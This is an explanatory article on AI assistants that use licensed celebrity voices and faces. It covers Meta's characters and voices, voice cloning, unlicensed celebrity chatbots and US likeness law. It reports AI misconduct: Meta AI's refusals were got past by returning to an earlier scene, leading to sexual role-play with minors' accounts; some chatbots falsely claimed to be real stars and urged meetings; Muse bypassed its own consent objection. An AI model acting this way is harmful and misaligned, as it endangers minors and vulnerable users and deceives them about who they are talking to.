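# Licensed likenesses of real people as AI assistant personas

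## Background: what is licensed and how an assistant is given a persona

A licensed persona is an identity presented by an AI assistant that uses a real person's likeness with permission from that person or their estate. Likeness means the voice, face, name and characteristic manner by which others recognise someone. Technology companies have bought these permissions from actors, athletes, musicians and social media creators since at least 2023, and the resulting products vary considerably in how much of the person's likeness they use.

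The British actress Judi Dench is one of the people who have licensed their voices. In September 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that its assistant, Meta AI, would soon answer aloud in the voice of Dench, Awkwafina, John Cena, Keegan-Michael Key or Kristen Bell (Meta, 2024). A user who asks for a recipe can then hear it in what sounds like Dench's voice, although Dench has never seen the recipe.

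*Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race* (Shaw, 2024) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Meta was offering millions of dollars for the right to record and use the actors' voices. Meta wanted many uses over a fixed term on a single project, while the actors' representatives wanted tighter limits. SAG-AFTRA, the main American union for screen actors, had separately agreed terms with Meta. The proposed uses included Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and augmented reality glasses, according to TheWrap's *Meta Offers Millions to Awkwafina, Judi Dench, Keegan-Michael Key*, which relied on reporting by the New York Times. On these accounts, the deal covered both studio recording time and permission to have a machine speak in the recorded voice on named products for a set period.

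An AI assistant with a licensed voice has no script to limit what it can say. Marketplace's *Dame Judi Dench could be your next AI voice assistant* mentions an earlier use of a celebrity voice, Arnold Schwarzenegger's driving directions on the navigation app Waze, which involved only a small range of dull sentences. The filmmaker and former actress Justine Bateman told Marketplace that it was "repulsive" to give away a voice so that it could "say anything to anybody". Matthew Belloni, who covers Hollywood for the media company Puck, guessed that the actors' contracts would let them get out if the chatbots went wrong.

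Even simple descriptions of the product can be inaccurate. The BBC's *Dame Judi Dench and John Cena to voice Meta AI chatbot* said that users could get information from "AI versions of" three of the actors. Meta had promised only its existing assistant with a different voice. An AI version of Awkwafina would be a different product and would need a separate licence.

### Four levels of use

It helps to sort these products by how far each one speaks or acts as the person.

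| Level | What it uses of the person | Who composes the words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A real voice on the default assistant | Voice | The language model, as the company's ordinary assistant | Judi Dench's voice on Meta AI |
| 2. A real face on a character with another name | Face | The language model, playing a character that the company devised | Kendall Jenner's face on "Billie" |
| 3. A chatbot that claims to be the person | Name, manner, opinions and memories, often with voice or face | The language model, working from instructions and material about the person | Influencers' AI versions of themselves |
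| 4. A replica that also acts or sells for the person | Any of the above, plus authority to do business in the person's name | The language model or the licensee's staff | Khaby Lame's "digital twin" |

Meta's earlier celebrity characters belong to level 2. Many of the 28 AI characters the company introduced in 2023 had the faces of public figures, and Meta (2023) explained that the faces were "representing the characters, not themselves". The model and television personality Kendall Jenner lent her face to a character called Billie. Meta compared this to an actor taking a film role, and Fortune (2023) reported the comparison but cautioned that younger users might not grasp it. The comparison is also inexact because a film actor speaks the lines and can refuse one, whereas a language model composes Billie's lines during each conversation.

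At level 3 the assistant no longer has a fictional name. Meta already let influencers train an AI to exchange text messages with their followers, and in September 2024 it extended this to something close to a video call (CNN, 2024). A follower who asks such a chatbot about its childhood or politics expects to hear about the influencer's. Neither is part of a likeness as defined above. A company can record a voice and photograph a face, but for opinions and memories it must either find a record of what the person thinks and remembers or let the model produce something plausible.

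Level 4 adds the power to do business. According to Fortune (2026), Khaby Lame, the most popular creator on TikTok, with more than 160 million followers, sold the company that manages his brand to Rich Sparkle Holdings of Hong Kong for $975 million in shares. The deal authorised an AI twin that would use his image, voice and behaviour to generate new material in several languages. It also covered livestream selling, endorsements and advertisements. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted that the licence extends to Lame's "behavioural patterns". These matter more than usual in his case because he became famous for silent videos in which he communicated through gesture, and those videos offer little precedent for a twin that talks viewers through a product.

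### From language model to persona

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers run it on books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations, and adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, until its predictions are good. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting human writing accurately requires some model of the writer. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, the program has to capture how Obama talks and what he would be likely to argue. After pre-training, a model can therefore write in the style of many people, real and invented. These probably include any celebrity with many interviews online, even before anyone has signed a licence.

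For an assistant, developers need one steady character. To get it, they format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's turns. In an early version from 2021, described by Marks and colleagues, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question, and the model continued in the same style. Developers now also train the model further on such dialogues to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is the Assistant persona, the default helpful character that users of a product such as Meta AI meet. According to what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, this character is one of many that the language model can simulate, and further training has made it more prominent and refined it.

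Suppose a company has licensed a well-known chef's persona and wants its assistant to answer as the chef. The cheapest method is to write a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user speaks. The prompt might contain the chef's name, a short biography, some favourite expressions and a list of subjects to avoid. The model receives the prompt as the opening of a text it has to continue, so its replies tend to fit the persona. The prompt does not change the model's weights, and the company can rewrite it in minutes or delete it when the licence runs out.

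Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples, which changes its weights. The company would gather transcripts of the chef's television programmes, or have writers draft dialogues in the chef's style, and train the model until its replies resemble them. The model then replies in that style without being instructed to. The style is also harder to remove, because there is no line of text to delete. A company that loses the licence has to stop using the altered weights and go back to an earlier copy of the model.

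Prompts are short, and fine-tuning is an unreliable way to teach a model exact facts, so developers often add retrieval. They load the chef's cookbooks, columns and interviews into a searchable store. When a user asks how long to rest a roast, software searches the store for the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then draw on the chef's own text in its reply. The weights again stay the same. If the store holds nothing on roasts, the model will usually still answer, either from its general training or by making something up, unless its instructions tell it to decline. The user may see no difference between such an answer and one based on the chef's text.

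### Cloning a voice

A company can make an assistant speak in a particular person's voice through voice cloning, which builds a synthetic voice from recordings of a real one. A speech model already trained on many speakers takes a short sample of the new speaker and generates new speech with the same qualities. OpenAI accepts samples of at most 60 seconds, and xAI's *Model Capabilities* gives a limit of 120 seconds for its service. OpenAI warns customers that the model reproduces "tone, cadence, energy, pauses, habits", so a cloned voice keeps some of the speaker's manner even when the words are not the speaker's own.

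OpenAI lets only eligible customers clone a voice from recordings. It also requires a second recording in which the same speaker reads a fixed consent statement, saying that the voice is theirs and that OpenAI may use it to create a synthetic voice model. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the wording. An estate could not clone a dead performer's voice this way, because the performer must read the statement. A living performer's statement only permits the voice to be created. A contract between the performer and the customer has to cover what the voice will say, to whom and for how long.

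Once a voice has been cloned, a developer using OpenAI's service enters its identification number in one field and the written instructions in another, and can change the instructions while keeping the voice. xAI's cloned voices are interchangeable with its built-in ones. One of OpenAI's published sample configurations has the model read the user's text aloud and add nothing. The same clone could therefore deliver a recipe from the default assistant, an advertiser's script or the reminiscences of a chatbot that claims to be the speaker. Moving from the first level of use to the third can technically require only a new system prompt, so contracts, laws and the supplier's own rules have to set the boundary.

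A company can also get a voice for its assistant without recording anyone. OpenAI can generate one from a written description of accent, pitch, texture and pace. In its instructions, OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person or public figure and warns that the voices may not be unique.

### Digital replicas, synthetic performers and soundalikes

A digital replica is a computer-generated voice or image that is readily identifiable as a particular real person. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term for both authorised and unauthorised replicas, whether or not AI produced them. Its definition covers video, images and audio recordings that "realistically but falsely depict an individual". Dench's voice on Meta AI is a false depiction in this sense because Dench did not speak the sentences users hear.

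The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in May of that year, similarly defines a digital replica in terms of a representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". Unlike the Copyright Office's wording, it also mentions transmissions, which is useful for assistants because a model generates their speech live. Both definitions cover only voice and appearance, so a chatbot that only types, under a celebrity's name and in the celebrity's style, would not be a digital replica, even though it would be a licensed persona if the celebrity had agreed to it.

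A synthetic performer, by contrast, is an AI-generated performer that nobody would recognise as a real person. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) requires that the figure not be based on an actual performer and that no live performer provide its voice. If the producers made it to resemble an actual performer, the union treats it as a digital replica. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a measure on advertising, relies on recognition alone and describes a figure "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". Under either definition, a fictional name is not enough to make a figure a synthetic performer, so Billie, who has Kendall Jenner's face, does not qualify.

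The two can look equally good on screen. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that they differ very little in capability. The main difference, he said, is that a replica is based on a union performer, and the producer must get that performer's consent and pay them.

A soundalike is a voice that resembles a known person's but is made from someone else's speech. The best-known recent dispute concerns Sky, a ChatGPT voice that CNN described as remarkably like Scarlett Johansson's and that OpenAI denied having based on her. A soundalike can also overlap with a digital replica, because a replica is defined by whether people recognize the person. For example, a synthetic voice built from an unknown actor's recordings might be so close to a star's that most listeners would identify it as the star's, which would arguably make it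 a replica too. Voices generated from a written description are even harder to classify, because a resemblance could arise without a single source speaker or any intention to copy.

### Two questions

Licensed personas first raise the question of who must agree, and to what. Dench could consent to a recording session in the ordinary way, but the sentences Meta AI would later speak in her voice did not yet exist. The requirements for consent grow as the product takes on the person's name, opinions and business. Other people may also be entitled to give consent, and the person may be unable to.

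Giving the default assistant a licensed voice does not change its words or, presumably, the character behind them. For a chatbot to claim to be a living actor, however, the model has to set aside or cover over the Assistant persona that its developers trained into it. The actor's agreement to a license does not determine whether the model then keeps a stable identity through a long conversation, or whether it still acknowledges being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know.

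## Celebrity personas that companies have launched

Companies put celebrity voices on assistants several years before those assistants ran on language models. These early versions raised few difficulties because the assistants composed little of what they said, and engineers had fixed most of the kinds of things they could say in advance. Google gave its Assistant the voice of the singer John Legend in 2019 and withdrew it in 2020. Legend's voice delivered only some answers, such as the weather forecast, and a standard voice gave the rest. Amazon began selling the actor Samuel L. Jackson's voice for Alexa in 2019. It later added the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal and the comedian Melissa McCarthy, then stopped selling all three in 2023. These were all level 1 products, which put a real person's voice on the default assistant.

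### Meta's characters with famous faces

In September 2023, Meta launched level 2 characters, which had a real person's face and an invented name. Its *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) listed 14 public figures who would "play" half of its 28 new AIs. Some roles were close to the person's own work. The chef Roy Choi played Max, a sous chef with cooking tips, and the American football player Tom Brady played Bru, who argues about sport. Roles further from the person's work included Perry, a golf professional played by the basketball player Chris Paul, and the Dungeon Master, played by the rapper Snoop Dogg, who leads the user through a fantasy adventure.

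Users typed messages to the characters in Meta's messaging apps. Llama 2, Meta's language model at the time, replied in text, and the celebrity's animated face reacted beside the reply by laughing or rolling its eyes. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a Dungeons and Dragons-style game with the Snoop Dogg character at the launch and said that spoken replies would come within a year. Most of the characters knew little about events after 2022. Of the fourteen with famous faces, only Bru and Perry could search the web.

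The characters' replies soon conflicted with the celebrities' other business interests. *Meta’s AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D’Amelio and Tom Brady* (Sternlicht, 2023) described tests of several characters before their general release. Charli D'Amelio was then the most-followed woman on TikTok and had a sponsorship deal with the coffee chain Dunkin. Her character, Coco, told one user that it did not "do" TikTok, and told Fortune that it did not really drink Dunkin because coffee made it jittery. Coco also said it preferred another clothing brand to the one D'Amelio had founded. Brady's character, Bru, seemed not to recognise his line of snacks.

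Meta repeated its comparison with actors and said that the similarities were limited and mostly physical. That may be a fair description of a level 2 licence. But Vickie Segar, who runs an agency that arranges deals between brands and influencers, told Sternlicht that an influencer who said she did not drink the sponsor's product would lose the contract at once. D'Amelio herself had not said this, but a company that uses her face to sell coffee might still object to a persona with her face declining it.

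Meta could not easily fix this by teaching Coco about D'Amelio's sponsors. Sternlicht pointed out that the character would then give free publicity to brands that might otherwise buy ads from Meta, and that banning brand names could work against the celebrity's interests. A Meta spokesperson said the company had not designed the characters to mention paying advertisers.

Children could also misunderstand the invented names. Sternlicht reported in *Parents and therapists worried about teen social media addiction* (2023) that the psychiatrist Elizabeth Adams asked her nine-year-old daughter why Kendall Jenner's character was called Billie. The girl guessed that Jenner was famous and did not want people to know it was her, which is close to the opposite of what Meta intended. The article also described a father who got an outdated and wrong baseball score from Bru, although it had access to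 search, and recommendations from Max for restaurants that did not exist. Choi's reputation as a chef presumably made Max's error easier to believe.

Sternlicht cited a report by the technology publication The Information that Meta was paying one star $5 million over two years for about six hours in a studio. That is more than $800,000 an hour, so Meta was plainly paying to use the star's face afterwards. The other thirteen people may have received much less.

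Meta closed the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024. The Information called this a reversal of the company's "first high-profile foray into consumer artificial intelligence". The contracts let Meta use the likenesses for two years, with an option to extend, according to the same report, as quoted in *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* (Siegler, 2024). Meta therefore gave up the characters with more than a year of paid rights left. It never released a second announced group, which included the adventurer Bear Grylls and the snowboarder Chloe Kim.

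A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had learned from the characters and that AI Studio, its tool for building chatbots, was "an evolution". AI Studio lets celebrities and creators make AI versions of themselves, which are level 3 products. It also lets everyone else make chatbots, which later caused Meta considerable trouble.

### Five actors' voices on Meta AI

Meta returned to level 1 in September 2024, when it announced five voices, including Dench's. This time the product used the actors' names, and the assistant had no invented character. The talks Shaw reported on had stalled several times that summer. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reported that the final deals were worth up to seven figures and, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta had assured the actors it would keep their voices out of sexually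 explicit discussions.

The Journal tested that assurance. From January 2025 its reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and with chatbots that users had built, some of them through accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta AI often refused sexual prompts or tried to change the subject, but the reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. The assistant took part in sexual role-play with the underage accounts, just as readily in the licensed voices. In one conversation it went on to a graphic scenario in Cena's voice with a user who identified as a 14-year-old girl.

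A second finding is more relevant to what the actors had licensed. When a tester asked the assistant in Cena's voice what would happen if the police discovered a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan, it narrated Cena's arrest by name and the end of his wrestling career, in the first person. Cena had supplied a voice for the default assistant, but a user's question was enough to turn it into a chatbot speaking as John Cena (level 3) within that conversation, without anyone at Meta changing a setting.

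In some tests, Meta's chatbots used the actors' voices to talk about romantic encounters as characters those actors had played, including Princess Anna, whom Kristen Bell voiced in the Disney film *Frozen*. Disney said that it had never authorised this and had demanded that Meta stop. Bell could not have given permission for Anna, because Disney owns the character.

Meta called the testing manipulative and said the use it described was so manufactured that it was hypothetical. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, the company also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over a 30-day period. If accurate, the figure supports Meta's claim that such exchanges were unusual. But because it is a share of all responses, it does not measure how many teenagers received such content, or how often the safeguards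 failed when a user pushed against them, which the Journal had tested.

Meta's own policy also contributed to the behaviour. People familiar with the decision told the Journal that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after Zuckerberg complained that the chatbots were too cautious. He complained after a hacker conference in 2023, so Meta had probably loosened the rule before it signed the actors. A Meta spokesperson denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

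After seeing the findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and sharply reduced explicit audio in the licensed voices. The second change suggests that Meta could have set a separate limit on those voices from the start. Days after the report, 404 Media found that Instagram had also blocked minors from AI Studio.

It is unclear whether Meta still offers the five voices. On its community forum, a user who had moved to second-generation smart glasses complained of losing them. Staff treated the loss as a fault, explaining how to find the celebrity voices in the app's settings and asking for a bug report. The voices had evidently lasted beyond the launch, but the posts are undated.

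### Voice marketplaces and digital twins

Meta had negotiated with each actor for one product, whereas voice marketplaces let many customers license a voice from a catalogue. ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, opened a marketplace for the voices of well-known people in November 2025, including the British actor Michael Caine. Speechify, an app that reads documents aloud, offers the voices of Snoop Dogg and the actress Gwyneth Paltrow.

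Much of this business falls outside the four levels because the customer supplies a finished text. AceShowbiz's *AI-Generated Michael Caine Voice Narrates New 13-Hour Odyssey Audiobook* (2026) describes a typical use, in which anyone can read the text beforehand to know what the voice will say. A customer who connects the same kind of voice to a language model has a level 1 assistant and can no longer know its words in advance. The game Fortnite did something similar in 2025 with a talking Darth Vader in James Earl Jones's voice.

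Customer service has its own voice suppliers, which don't use celebrities. In June 2026, the company Voices began offering recordings by professional voice actors for AI agents that answer customers' calls, according to *Voices launches AI customer service voice platform* (Lagonsin, 2026). The actors read custom scripts, partly so that the cloned voice will pronounce a client's brand names correctly. Voices matches actors to clients on 20 variables, including language and style, and says hiring takes under 24 hours on average. This is again a level 1 product, although hardly any callers will know whose voice they are hearing.

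Companies also license faces on similar terms. Nuance Labs of Seattle released an avatar called Emma on 9 November 2026 that holds live conversations with lifelike expressions. Skinner (2026) reported in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* that Emma has the face of Courtney Goffney, an actress and dancer who got the part through an audition. Emma is level 2, like Billie, but Goffney, unlike Jenner, was not famous beforehand. The avatar made her recognisable, and strangers now approach her in public. She told Skinner that she had not expected anything on this scale. Actors who license their faces while unknown set their price and conditions before they can tell how many people will associate the avatar's words with them.

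The Australian footballer Cristian Volpato has licensed a "digital twin" to Callandor, a Los Angeles company. *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (Blake, 2026) gives two dates for the deal, 14 September and 24 October. Callandor keeps a registry of what Volpato permits, which brands can consult to build approved campaigns from his likeness, voice and recorded movements without negotiating a new contract. Blake notes that this arrangement gives Volpato less control over individual deals. The twin sells on his behalf, which puts it at level 4 with Khaby Lame's, but Blake doesn't describe fans talking to it. Callandor's pilot campaigns had not yet shown whether the income was worth the risk.

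### Personas that nobody licensed

Unlicensed celebrity chatbots were already available on Character.AI, a companion service on which users write the characters. The service became known partly for them, and its users made chatbots of living performers without their consent. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Its failure is therefore weak evidence about celebrity chatbots in particular. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and Character.AI said the service would keep running.

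Meta's own apps also hosted celebrity chatbots made without permission. In 2023, when it announced its plans for creators, Meta promised that their AIs would have to be "sanctioned by them and directly controlled by the creator". In August 2025 Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others. Over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted they were the real people, and they routinely made sexual advances and suggested meeting in person. Users had built many of them, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Swift.

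Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company's rules prohibited direct impersonation but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parodies. Reuters found that some had no label. The parody defence is also hard to reconcile with the chatbots' behaviour, since a parody works only if the audience knows it is one, and these chatbots claimed to be the real celebrities. Meta deleted about a dozen of them shortly before the article appeared. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA warned that a chatbot claiming to be a star could encourage the obsessive fans who already pose a danger to performers.

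Licensed and unlicensed personas sometimes overlapped. Reuters had also reported that month on the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive difficulties. A Meta chatbot had suggested that he visit it in New York, and he had a fatal fall on the way. The chatbot was a variant of a persona Meta had created with Kendall Jenner. Meta had shut down its celebrity characters the year before, but reports of the death still named Jenner, who had no part in what the chatbot wrote.

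Meta's newest assistant, Muse, is an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, such as making phone calls, and it doesn't need a ready-made celebrity character. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 and it reached the top of the American iPhone download chart, according to Pearl (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*. By October a WIRED journalist had found that it would hold sexual conversations. Meta considers this acceptable, according to the headline of a Hungarian account of that test, PCWPlus.hu's *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni*.

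Fans told the adult performer Vanniall that they "practised" talking to her with chatbots, Cole (2026) reported in *No One Is Like This*. In November, Vanniall posed as such a fan and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Muse agreed to stay in character until told to stop. It refused an instruction that the character should never say no, and when Vanniall suggested that it research her work and consent on her behalf, it refused again, replying that "her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay". But it did play a "fictional" version of her that Cole found indistinguishable from the real one, and the scene became sexually explicit with light prompting.

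Vanniall had based the scenario on a real convention, where a fan had grabbed her and let go only when she threatened to call security. She wanted to know whether Muse would discourage a user who behaved like that. Instead, it escalated each advance. One performer's test cannot establish how often Muse does this, but it shows that the model could produce the correct objection and then bypass it by calling the character fictional. Meta had used a similar device for Billie, but Jenner had signed a contract.

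### Evidence of demand

Meta's 2023 characters are the closest thing to a market test of licensed personas, and they did poorly. The Information, quoted by Siegler, found that none gained a large following compared with the celebrity's own account. Follower counts are an imperfect measure because people can chat with a character without following it. But Meta could see how many conversations people had with the characters, and it shut them down even though it had already paid for the rights.

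There is no comparable evidence for the actors' voices. Meta said in September 2024 that more than 400 million people used Meta AI each month and 185 million each week, but those figures cover the whole assistant, and Meta gave them before it had released the five voices. The Journal reported in 2025 that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users, and that people mainly used the AI personas for companionship, although Meta's staff had tried to interest them in holiday planning and homework.

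Reuters reported that counters on the Meta employee's chatbots, which included unlicensed celebrity personas, showed more than 10 million interactions in total. Stone had described the chatbots as product testing. The total includes characters not based on celebrities, such as a "Roman Empire Simulator", and an interaction could be a single message, so the number of people who talked to the unlicensed Taylor Swift chatbot is unknown.

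Siegler has suggested that the licensed characters failed because users knew they were not talking to the celebrity and the novelty wore off. The popularity of chatbots that claimed to be the real person would fit this, but a simpler explanation could also be that those chatbots flirted, whereas Coco talked about dancing. Testing the two explanations would require comparing how many users return to a licensed chatbot that claims a celebrity's identity and to an equally well-behaved one with an invented name. Emma's success also complicates Siegler's idea, because people crowded to talk to a face they had never seen before.

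In March 2026 the AI company Machined.ai asked 1,523 Americans which celebrity they would most like as the voice of their assistant, according to WBIW's *The Voice Conundrum* (2026). Morgan Freeman came first with 27.2%, followed by Scarlett Johansson with 14.4% and Tom Hanks with 12.8%. Respondents could pick a favourite without wanting a celebrity voice or being willing to pay for one, so the results do not measure demand. Freeman, Johansson and the broadcaster David Attenborough, who came fourth, have all publicly opposed unauthorised copies of their voices.

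A better measure would be the share of Meta AI's voice users who chose one of the five actors and were still using that voice a month later. Meta could calculate this. The Journal did not report it, though it had sources among the people who built the chatbots.

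## The legal right to control one's voice and likeness

In many American states, the right of publicity lets people sue a company for using their identity commercially without permission, which means they can also charge for permission. When Meta paid John Cena and four other actors for their voices, part of what it bought was their agreement not to sue, since a voice is not owned in the way a house is. Congress has never enacted a federal version, so the right differs from state to state. California's version matters most for assistants because many performers and technology companies work there.

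### A claim under California law

California has two forms of the right, and a person can rely on both in the same lawsuit. The first comes from common law, which judges develop by deciding cases. To win under it, a person has to prove that the defendant used their identity without their consent, that the defendant gained a commercial or other advantage from the use, and that the use injured them.

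The second form is section 3344 of the state's Civil Code, which protects a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. A company is liable only if it knowingly used one of these on or in a product, or to advertise or sell something, and the use was directly connected with the commercial purpose. A company that sold an assistant with Cena's recorded voice without asking him would very probably be liable. The section exempts news, public affairs and sports coverage, and political campaigns.

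The common law protects more aspects of a person's identity than the statute lists. Vanna White, the hostess of the television show *Wheel of Fortune*, sued Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the show's. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the robot was not White's likeness under section 3344, but that a jury could still find that Samsung had used her identity. Judge Alex Kozinski later objected that this gave celebrities control over anything that reminded the public of them. The statute covers only a person's actual voice, while the common law also covers deliberate imitation of a well-known voice, as lawsuits by the singers Bette Midler and Tom Waits established.

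People who license their likenesses can limit their consent, and they may sue if a product exceeds those limits. The rock band No Doubt licensed its members' likenesses to the publisher Activision for the 2009 video game *Band Hero*. Players could unlock the animated musicians and make them perform other artists' songs, and the band sued, arguing that it had agreed to only a few songs. Activision claimed that the game was protected speech. California courts accept that defence when a work adds enough creative material to become more than a likeness, but in 2011 an appeals court rejected it because the figures were literal copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous. An actor could make an argument similar to No Doubt's if users can steer the actor's licensed voice into subjects the contract forbids, although the outcome would depend on the contract's wording.

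A celebrity's injury is usually financial, such as the loss of the fee that the company would otherwise have paid. People whose voice or likeness has no market value can claim a minimum of $750 under the statute, but that amount doesn't grow with the number of uses. In a 2008 case, a company had put a man's name on more than 14,000 certificates without permission, and the court awarded him $750 in total. An unknown actor whose voice was used to answer millions of questions might therefore get very little unless they could prove a larger loss or claim a share of the profits. They would also have to pay the company's legal fees if they lost.

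### Copyright protects recordings

American copyright protects original works fixed in a lasting form, such as a novel on paper or a song on tape. It covers a recording of Judi Dench reading a poem but not her voice itself, because a voice is an ability to make sounds rather than a particular set of sounds.

Copyright in a recording also covers only the sounds actually on it. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. A cloned voice produces new speech, so its output doesn't infringe the copyright in old recordings merely by resembling them. The company may have infringed by copying those recordings to build the clone, but that claim belongs to their owner, which for a film or an album is often the studio or the label.

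Copyright can defeat a performer's right of publicity. The singer Debra Laws sued Sony over a Jennifer Lopez song that sampled one of Laws's recordings under a license from Laws's record company. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the claim over her voice, reasoning that she was objecting to the use of a copyrighted recording and that federal copyright law overrides state law on that subject. Oddly, a performer may therefore have a better claim against an imitation than against a genuine recording that somebody else had the power to license.

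A company that creates a licensed persona may need permission from both the person and whoever controls the recordings it uses. Kristen Bell, for example, could license her voice to Meta, but Disney controls the recordings of her in *Frozen*.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee was the first state to rewrite its right of publicity with AI voices in mind. Its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024, added voice to the state's existing protections for a person's name, photograph and likeness. The Act defines voice as a sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular individual, whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. California leaves protection against simulated voices to the common law.

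The Act also covers more than advertising and merchandise. Someone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public is liable if they know that the person has not authorised it, so a fan who releases a free song in a cloned voice could be liable. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract to them. The Act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, including news, criticism and parody.

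The Act also adds liability for companies that distribute software or a service whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. A website that offers an unlicensed Dolly Parton voice generator is clearly covered. The rule probably doesn't cover OpenAI's and xAI's voice services, even though their technology could clone her voice, because customers mostly use them for other voices. A court would have to decide whether the rule covers a general service that customers mostly used to copy singers.

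### The right that the NO FAKES Act would create

S. 4591, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would give every individual, famous or not, a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, even if they have never earned money from their voice. Eight Democrats and eight Republicans introduced it. The right would be an unusual form of property because living people could license it but not transfer it, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A business deal like Khaby Lame's could include a licence but not the right itself.

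The bill limits what a living person can sign:

- A licence can last at most ten years. A longer one would be valid only for the first ten.
- It must be in writing and include a "reasonably specific description" of how the licensee intends to use the replica.
- An adult must sign in person. The version introduced in May would have accepted the signature of an authorised representative, but the Judiciary Committee removed this for living adults.
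- A licence involving someone under 18 can last five years at most, ends on their eighteenth birthday and needs a court's approval.

None of these limits would apply to licences signed before the law was enacted, or to licences governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas. In the second case, Congress would in effect be trusting unions to negotiate their own protections.

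When a licence ends, the licensee may continue to use works that already contain the replica, as the licence allowed. This rule suits a film but is harder to apply to an assistant, which generates new speech every time someone uses it. The natural reading is that the assistant must stop speaking in the voice, while old recordings of its answers may stay online. However, the provision also covers replicas in a "transmission", so a licensee could argue otherwise.

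After death the right would pass to heirs and last ten years. The heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by filing a notice and showing authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the previous two years. The committee made renewal much easier for performers' estates by accepting, as evidence of use, the commercial availability of a recording or film in which the person is recognisable. An actor with one film on a streaming service would presumably qualify. The right would also cover people who died before the law passed. If the person had been dead at least ten years, the heirs would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and show use in the two years before its enactment.

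### Liability, platforms and tools

The bill would make a person or company liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public. As in Tennessee, it also covers tools designed primarily, or marketed, to replicate specific people without authorisation, and tools with little other commercial use. Suppliers of other tools would not be liable merely because customers could use them to make replicas. That would probably protect the supplier of a general assistant that a user talks into imitating a singer, but probably not a company that chose the singer's voice for its assistant, since that company would be transmitting the replica itself.

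Platforms that mainly carry users' uploads would have to register an agent to receive complaints. After a valid complaint, a platform would have to remove the replica as soon as feasible, along with later uploads of the same file, which it would recognise by a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file's contents. It would have no general duty to look for replicas that nobody had reported. An assistant such as ChatGPT is not mainly a place for users' uploads, so its developer would fall under a different rule unless it chose to register. The developer would be liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the replica was unauthorised, and it could escape liability by withdrawing the replica promptly once it found out.

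A successful claimant would receive the larger of two sums. One is their actual loss plus the defendant's profits from the replica. The other is a fixed amount that depends on the defendant:

| Defendant | For each work containing an unauthorised replica | For each prohibited tool or service |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 | $25,000 |
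| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |

The bill sets fixed damages of $25,000 per work but doesn't settle whether an assistant is one work or each of its conversations is a separate work. A developer that used an unlicensed voice in a million conversations could owe $25,000 under the first reading or $25 billion under the second. The bill's drafters seem to have had songs and videos in mind.

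The exceptions cover news, public affairs and sports, as well as commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. A documentary or biographical work may portray someone with a replica, and may fictionalise to some degree, as long as it doesn't give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions apply if the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. A label disclosing that AI made the replica, or that nobody authorised it, is not a defence.

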